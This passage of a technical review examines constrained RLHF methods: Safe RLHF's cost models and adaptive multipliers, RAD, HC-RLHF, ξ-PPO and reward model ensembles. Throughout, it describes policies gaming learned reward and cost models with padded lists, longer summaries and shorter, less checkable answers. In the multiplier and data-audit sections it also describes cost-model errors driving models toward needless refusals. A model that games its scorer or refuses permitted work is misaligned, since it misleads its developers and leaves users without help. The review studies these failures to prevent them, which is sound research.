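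Its cost scale offers some protection that the penalty doesn't. Costs run from 0 to 1, with harmful answers above 0.5, so no safe answer can offset much harm. If the average cost were at most 0.1, no more than 20% of answers could score above 0.5. The floor on learned cost suggested earlier would give Safe RLHF the same kind of protection.

The paper also proves that a large enough fixed weight $\lambda$ keeps the average cost close to the limit. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective must score at least as well on it as the best policy within the limit. Its penalty therefore can't exceed the extra reward it gains, and its average cost can exceed the limit by at most the range of possible rewards divided by $\lambda$. The published theorem uses the largest reward magnitude instead of the range, which is too small by a factor of up to two if rewards can be negative. With rewards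 spanning ten points and the paper's weight of 20, the excess could reach 0.5. This guarantee is loose, since the cost scale runs from 0 to 1, and it applies only to the learned cost.

### Limiting the distribution of costs

Another remedy is to compare whole distributions of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which sorts the costs of the starting model's answers and the trained policy's answers, then compares them at each quantile, such as the median or the 90th percentile. If the trained policy's cost is no higher at any quantile, its distribution is safer in a strong sense called first-order stochastic dominance.

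Exact dominance is hard to train for, so RAD substitutes a requirement on the total improvement:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\; 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, $w(q)$ is a weight and $\kappa$ is the required improvement, which Chittepu and colleagues set at 10. The formula counts quantiles where cost fell and omits those where it rose. They note that meeting this requirement doesn't prove dominance.

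With equal weights, the requirement is weaker than an ordinary limit on the average. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so any policy that lowers its average by ten points must have improvements of at least ten. But a policy can have improvements of ten without lowering its average that much. Suppose half of the starting model's answers cost 5 and half cost −5, and training moves them to 15 and −27. Averaged over all answers, the improvements come to 11, which meets the requirement, although the average has fallen by only six points and the harmful answers have become worse.

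Weighting the quantiles unequally addresses compensation. One option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the worst answers, up to a chosen share of the total. In this example, CVaR over the worst half would show no improvement, so the policy would be rejected. Other options give every quantile some weight but give more to the high-cost ones.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini judged which policy's answers were less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. The last three columns show each RAD policy's results against Safe RLHF.

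| Weighting | Safe, by cost model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| One quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The policy with equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF, which is consistent with the algebra. The power and exponential weightings had the clearest leads, about ten and eight points respectively. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation across three random seeds. The CVaR policy had a higher average learned cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers, which is the trade-off a remedy for compensation should produce.

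The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, but its classifications were a poor guide to GPT-4o-mini's judgments. It classified the fewest answers as safe for the policy that targets one quantile, yet GPT-4o-mini picked that policy over Safe RLHF slightly more often than not. The two evaluations used different prompts, which may explain some of this. Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model on rankings alone, so a score of zero doesn't mark a boundary that people set between safe and harmful answers. RAD's constraint doesn't need such a boundary because it compares the policy with its starting model, but the percentages of safe answers depend on one.

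### How a cost error changes the multiplier

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\, J$$

$J$ is the average learned cost minus the threshold, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Dai and colleagues estimate this average cost from a moving average of recent costs.

The third round used $\alpha = 0.04$, a starting $\lambda$ of 1 and a threshold of −3. Suppose the cost model gives an average cost of −5 when the true average is −1. Then $J = -2$, so $\ln \lambda$ falls by 0.08 and $\lambda$ drops to about 0.92. With the true average, $J$ would be $+2$ and $\lambda$ would rise to about 1.08. The cost model's underestimate of harm therefore weakens the penalty when it should become stronger.

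If the cost model scores every answer four points too low, the error cancels out under a fixed weight but causes an adaptive multiplier to set the wrong weight. In the earlier Gaussian example, lowering average cost by three points required a multiplier of 0.2. With this error, the policy would appear to meet the limit before training began, so the optimal multiplier would be zero.

The update has an extra $\lambda$ because the derivative of $\lambda J$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$ is $\lambda J$. This factor makes each step larger when $\lambda$ is larger. The table applies the formula repeatedly with $J$ held constant.

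| Updates | $\lambda$ when cost is 2 above the threshold | $\lambda$ when cost is 2 below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3.96 | 0.55 |
| 13 | 16.48 | 0.48 |

Without the extra factor, ten updates would multiply $\lambda$ by 2.2 in one case and divide it by 2.2 in the other. In a real run, a higher $\lambda$ should lower the cost and stop $\lambda$ from growing. False alarms can prevent this by keeping the average measured cost high even when the answers are safe.

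If false alarms raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 4, the reward's share of the combined signal would fall from a half to a fifth. The policy would then favour answers with reliably low costs, which are often refusals. In one example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer advises calling a locksmith or waiting. The Safe RLHF cost model rated this harmless answer harmful, with a score of 0.80. If a cost model also flags refusals, even refusing everything might not lower the average cost, and $\lambda$ would keep rising.

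When the cost model underrates harm, the effects are slower but can last. If $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.1, bringing it back to 1 takes more than 110 updates with average cost two points above the threshold, and the first round has only about 300 steps. A floor under the multiplier would help. Peng and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 or above in their RePO runs and in their own Safe RLHF run, and that floor would have prevented the drop to 0.92.

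### High-confidence limits

Even with a perfect cost model, an average over a sample of answers can differ from the average over all prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this sampling error with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside for a final test and train the policy on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

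$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau$$

$\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are the sample mean and standard deviation, $\tau$ is the limit, and $K$ depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence. The constraint also penalizes spread, so costs of −10 and 5 count as worse than two costs of −2.5. This slightly discourages offsetting harmful answers with safe ones, though unusually safe answers add to the spread as much as unusually harmful ones.

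After training, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost of answers to the reserved prompts. It releases the policy only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the chance of releasing a policy whose average learned cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

This guarantee doesn't cover errors in the cost model, which can be much larger than sampling error. With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 10 in the costs, the confidence bound is about 0.2 points above the measured average, while the cost model's error in the worked step above was four points. Chittepu and colleagues left out the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to define the cost model's zero point. A policy can therefore pass with high confidence without meeting any safety standard that people set. The guarantee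 also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every policy trained with HC-RLHF passed the method's test and stayed within the limit on a large held-out set. Thirty successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result supports the guarantee but doesn't show that it is conservative. In single runs with Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

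In a more independent comparison on 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF better than Safe RLHF on harmlessness 46 times and worse 29 times. For helpfulness, the counts were 55 and 30. The harmlessness lead is barely larger than chance would explain. It could also come from a stricter limit, since HC-RLHF's target for average cost is lower than Safe RLHF's at the same $\tau$. A Safe RLHF run with a slightly lower threshold would test this.

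### Keeping the multiplier from swinging

A multiplier can oscillate even when every cost is correct, as Stooke and colleagues found in control tasks. In Safe RLHF, the moving average makes this worse because $\lambda$ responds to slightly outdated costs.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the swings with a simpler problem in which one player adjusts $x$ to raise the product $xy$ while another adjusts $y$ to lower it. They should settle at zero. But if both take steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, their distance from zero grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ each time, so they spiral outwards. The average over many steps can still be close to the solution, but a developer releases the final policy, not an average of all the earlier ones.

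Their remedy, the optimistic primal-dual method, anticipates where the cost is heading. If $g_t$ is the current slope for the multiplier, the update uses

$$2g_t - g_{t-1} = g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$$

which is the current slope plus its latest change. Suppose the slope has fallen from 2 to 0.5. An ordinary update would keep raising the multiplier, but the corrected slope is −1, so the multiplier starts to fall before the policy overshoots. This resembles Stooke and colleagues' term for the rate of change. It also amplifies noise. If the errors in successive slopes are independent and equally large, the correction multiplies their variance by five.

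Li and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and bounded scores, the final policy and multiplier converge to the constrained optimum. With a neural network and noisy updates, they converge only to a region around it. In a two-answer example, the policy breaks the constraint if it chooses the higher-reward answer more than 30% of the time. That share kept oscillating under ordinary updates but settled at 30% under optimistic updates.

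They then trained Alpaca-7B with Beaver-v1's reward and cost models. To make ordinary training unstable, they chose a policy learning rate about five times that of Safe RLHF's first round and a multiplier learning rate 50 times as high. The optimistic method met the constraint and earned more reward, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety scores. The same learned models supplied the training signal and the final scores, so the result supports stability but doesn't show whether the policy exploited those models. If the cost model is wrong, a stable multiplier could settle just as reliably on the wrong value.

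Limiting the multiplier is a simpler defence. *Safe RLHF-V* reports that ordinary updates could cause models that handle images to collapse. Its "Budget Bound" keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a chosen maximum. In the published training curve, $\lambda$ quickly reached the maximum and stayed there while the policy became safer. It then oscillated along with reward and cost before falling to zero. A cap limits how far false alarms can push the policy towards refusal, but it also stops $\lambda$ from rising when the policy needs a heavier penalty to meet the cost limit.

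The same paper compared fixed and adaptive multipliers at several starting values on Qwen2-VL-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. With a fixed multiplier, results depended heavily on the chosen value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With an adaptive multiplier, win rates for both helpfulness and safety stayed near 70% at every starting value. The comparison didn't vary the cap, so it can't show how much of this stability came from the cap.

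Setting the multiplier once avoids oscillation. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this without training the policy. They estimate the optimal multiplier from a frozen model's answers to a small set of prompts, much as Huang and colleagues do before training. The system then generates several answers to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

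This approach improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness and performed nearly as well as some methods that fine-tune the model. But it still limits only the average cost, so low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones. The multiplier is also fixed, so it can't be adjusted if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

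## What do other systems with one or several reward models show?

Some researchers have measured exploitation more directly than the Safe RLHF experiments did, by comparing a training score with a separate measure of quality. None of them compared a blended preference model with separate reward and cost models. Constraints helped when researchers knew the score beyond which quality fell, but in a later test a constraint held the learned score steady while quality kept changing. Separately trained reward models also shared many errors, so adding a second model doesn't necessarily catch the first one's mistakes. An audit of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data found labeling flaws that could also cause errors in a separate harm model.

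### Where quality peaks with two scores

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early, fairly small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They rewarded it with two scores. One came from METEOR, a standard formula that compares an answer's wording with a reference answer's. The other came from an "intent" classifier, which checks whether the answer does the same kind of thing as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

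The experiment measured quality by averaging six other text statistics, three for similarity to the reference and three for diversity. This average was meant to fall once training pushed either score too far, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show how two scores interact when exploitation occurs, but not how often it occurs.

Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each of two scores alone, with no KL penalty. In both cases quality rose and then fell, and they called the turning point the score's "proxy point". They then plotted quality against both scores at once and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points. They attribute the difference to correlation between the scores. That is plausible, but they tested only one pair of scores and didn't vary how strongly the two were correlated.

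A small original calculation shows why correlation would matter. Suppose quality depends on two scores, $a$ and $b$:

$$Q = a + b - \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{b^2}{2}$$

Quality is highest when both scores equal 1. If a developer trains on $a$ alone, the apparent peak depends on what happens to $b$.

| Change in $b$ for each point gained on $a$ | Value of $a$ at which quality peaks |
|---|---|
| Rises by 0.5 | 1.2 |
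| None | 1.0 |
| Falls by 0.5 | 0.4 |

On dangerous prompts, helpfulness and harmlessness probably resemble the last row, since a fuller answer does more harm. Training on helpfulness alone would make overall quality fall early even if the reward model made no errors, because the training would neglect safety, not because the policy would exploit the reward model.

### Stopping each score at its peak

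Moskovitz and colleagues then used the proxy points as thresholds. Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score $R_i$ to average exactly its threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Each score has a multiplier that adapts during training, as in Safe RLHF, but here it can range from −1 to 1. When a score passes its threshold, the multiplier can turn negative, and training then pushes the score back down. Safe RLHF's multiplier never goes below zero, so it can't discourage a policy from making safe answers look even safer. Safe RLHF also sets no upper limit on reward.

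ξ-PPO ended with the highest measured quality across five random seeds. A variant that treated the thresholds as minimums did slightly worse, possibly because its intent score kept rising past the threshold. Another variant maximized the ordinary weighted sum with a ceiling on each score. It did worse still, and in an example run its multipliers and scores swung widely.

The comparison with fixed weights was more careful than the one in the Safe RLHF study. The researchers chose the weights for ordinary PPO from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO still did better, and it was more stable when they trained both methods for three times as long. Part of its advantage probably came from the thresholds, but another baseline that used thresholds with fixed weights also did worse, so adapting the weights probably helped too.

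The thresholds needed to be accurate. Quality rose quickly but levelled off at a lower value when they were 10% too low, and it suffered when they were 10% too high because training pushed the scores beyond the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the joint surface also worked better than those found for one score at a time.

Finding the thresholds took several full training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting them within a single run. Their search tried a pair of thresholds, measured quality, and moved toward better pairs. It produced good results with much less total training, although the range of workable thresholds was small, which made a good pair easier to find. In both approaches, they used the same quality measure to choose the thresholds and evaluate the final policies, so the evaluation was not independent.

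Safe RLHF's thresholds of 0 and −3 don't mark the point where lowering the learned cost stops reducing the harm that people see in the answers. A developer could find that point by having people rate answers throughout a trial run, then keep later runs from lowering the cost past it.

### The same constraint on a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO with a learned reward model. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold model, in place of people, to relabel 30,000 examples. They then trained proxy reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on these examples and started the policy from Alpaca-7B. To set the threshold, they ran ordinary PPO several times, noted the learned score at which the gold score began to fall, and used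 the most cautious value.

The constraint kept the learned score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing and answer lengths varied unpredictably. A threshold on an average score can't rule this out, because many policies have the same average. A policy could replace good answers with overrated ones that earn the same score. Safe RLHF's expected-cost constraint has this weakness too, so a steady learned cost doesn't guarantee a steady level of harm.

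Moskovitz and colleagues may have obtained a better result partly because half of their quality measure compared answers with a reference, much as METEOR does. The later experiment is the more realistic test of constraints, but it used one reward model and no cost model, so it can't show whether separating the two aims would have helped.

Dai, Chen and colleagues also looked at where the reward model made its errors. They estimated how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) would be at its position in the reward model's training data, and called an answer "supported" if it contained no very unlikely tokens. Across three repeated PPO experiments, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58% to 62% of those involving unsupported ones. Unsupported answers became more common as training continued.

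This problem affects two scoring models as well as one. If both learned from the same answers, as in Safe RLHF, both probably become less reliable when the policy produces unfamiliar ones.

As a remedy, Dai, Chen and colleagues propose assigning a very low value to any step that leaves the supported region. They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o as the judge. Under ordinary PPO, the win rate against the starting model fell from 50.8% after 79 steps to 46.8% after 158, while the learned reward kept rising. With the remedy, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. The method therefore reduced exploitation of a single score without adding a second one.

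### Do separately trained reward models share errors?

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. If the models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make exploitation harder.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* gives the more favourable evidence. The researchers trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. In one version, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. They tried three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

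In one test, the system sampled up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the best combined score. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by as much as 75% compared with a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimization, but the other two ways of combining them prevented it. Under PPO, those two methods reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

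Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about answers that one of them had picked as the best of a large sample. Models from a different pretraining run scored those answers much lower than models from the same run did. Reward models with the same pretrained base therefore share errors that accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't reveal.

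Ensembles still helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. On a summarization task, the answers chosen by such an ensemble had a 90% win rate against the starting model's. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single model. Under reinforcement learning, however, Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of exploitation that every member of an ensemble rewarded:

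- On an assistant task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source.
- When the researchers trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

Ensembles helped relatively little in the last case, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the narrow aim led all the reward models to favor the same simple strategy of writing less. A cost model could have a similar problem, because its aim is also narrow and refusing is also a simple strategy. Relatedly, Wang and colleagues note that automatic checkers for mathematics and code can reward a correct final answer that the model reached by guessing.

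Adding more models doesn't remove the errors they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows, the true quality from training on its average score approaches the quality from training on the average of all the models that the same process could have produced. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. The result is the ideal policy if the models are right on average, but the policy learns any bias they share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 0.5, of which 0.3 is common to all the models and 0.2 is independent. Averaging five models lowers the total to 0.34, but no number of models can lower it below 0.3.

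Shared errors also affect the models used to judge policies. Eisenstein and colleagues rated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. PaLM 2's ratings revealed more exploitation, which supports the earlier concern about judging Safe RLHF with its unified models.

### Why a reward model and a cost model are not an ensemble

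The reward models in an ensemble estimate the same quantity, so disagreement between them is a sign of error. A reward model and a cost model estimate different quantities, so neither agreement nor disagreement between their scores indicates an error. Clear instructions for a crime should get a high reward and a high cost, and a recipe should get a high reward and a low cost. A cost model also can't correct an inflated helpfulness score the way a second reward model might.

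Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. When cost is subtracted from reward, independent errors instead add up, and errors in the same direction partly cancel, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

The evidence on ensembles therefore indicates that two scorers that share a pretrained base and a set of training answers will probably be unreliable on the same kinds of answers. These experiments didn't test whether that does more damage with separate reward and cost models than with one blended model.

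Developers could use ensembles in either design. For harm, the cautious choice is to use the highest cost that any member gives. But the highest or lowest score in an ensemble means little unless all the members' scores share the same zero. Safety labels give cost models that shared zero, while Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to their training loss to get one.

### Comparing the designs without training a policy

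Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive a formula that could make the missing comparison much cheaper. Let $S$ be any learned score, either a blended score or reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and let $J$ be an independent judge's rating. If training on $S$ reached the exact optimum, the average rating for a given prompt would change by

$$\Delta_J = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(J,\; \frac{e^{S/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{S/\beta}\big]}\right)$$

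Every term on the right-hand side comes from the starting model's answers. Replacing $J$ with $S$ gives the predicted rise in the learned score. Once the two predictions are on a common scale, the difference between them is the predicted exploitation. A researcher could calculate it for each design from the same answers, so differences in PPO settings would not affect the comparison. The researchers suggest a similar calculation for choosing between reward models.

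The estimate typically needed several hundred answers to each prompt before the predicted gain settled, and more when the KL penalty was weak, so the judge would probably have to be a model. The calculation also describes an ideal policy. On a safety task and a summarization task, PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained much less reward than the theoretical limit at the same KL distance, while picking the best of many samples came close to it. Best-of-many sampling would therefore be a good second test, because it puts nearly the greatest possible pressure on each score. Neither test would show what happens when reinforcement learning finds answers that the starting model almost never gives.

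### Anthropic's mixed preference data

Anthropic measured exploitation in 2022, during its early work on helpful and harmless assistants. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, it trained two preference models on separate parts of its data, then used one to train the policy and the other to judge the results. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting model. The gap probably understates exploitation, because the two preference models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

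The experiment didn't include separate reward and cost models, so it shows that a learned preference score was exploited but not whether separation would reduce the exploitation. The method would also work for Safe RLHF. A team could split its data in half, train a reward model and a cost model on each half, then use one pair to train the policy and the other to measure exploitation.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audits both parts of Anthropic's data and reports that developers have used it to train more than 200 models. In the helpfulness part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. In the harmlessness part, which came from red teaming, they marked the more harmful one. Unlike the Safe RLHF team, Anthropic deliberately gave crowdworkers no definition of harm.

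The auditors then read a random tenth of the harmlessness conversations, about 4,200, and classified the answers that crowdworkers had preferred.

| Preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The auditors made these judgements themselves, and their standard may be too strict for some prompts. A few crowdworkers had asked harmless questions that didn't call for a refusal, such as what to write with alphabet soup. Even so, the acceptable share is low enough to suggest a serious problem.

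The harmful answers in the last row come from pairs in which both answers were harmful. Safe RLHF's safety labels address this problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a similar example, in which an answer that opens with a refusal but then gives malicious instructions still beats one that gives the instructions directly. A separate cost model trained only on rankings would learn from the same misleading comparisons.

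Separate rankings help more with the unhelpful answers. Nonsense is usually safe, so a cost model is correct to give it a low cost. Anthropic's harmlessness data, however, doesn't record when the preferred answer was useless, and Chehbouni and colleagues warn that models may learn to imitate such failures. Safe RLHF's annotators also rank the same pair for helpfulness, so the reward model learns to give nonsense a low score. That advantage would remain if the two rankings were merged into one ordering.

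The two parts of Anthropic's data also cover different subjects. Helpfulness conversations are often about cooking, history or holidays, while harmlessness conversations involve slurs, crime and digital piracy. The only topic the auditors found in both was general back-and-forth between user and assistant. A single preference model could learn to recognize the type of prompt and apply the standard for that type, without learning how to weigh helpfulness against harm when one answer involves both.

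The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "American", "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. A scorer could learn to treat the mention of a religion as a sign of danger. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three older models, with 3 billion parameters or fewer, on versions of the data. They found that the training could make models more overcautious about some demographic groups than others. This result shows what policies can learn from the labels. It doesn't show how policies exploit a score, but a cost model trained on the same prompts could learn the same association.
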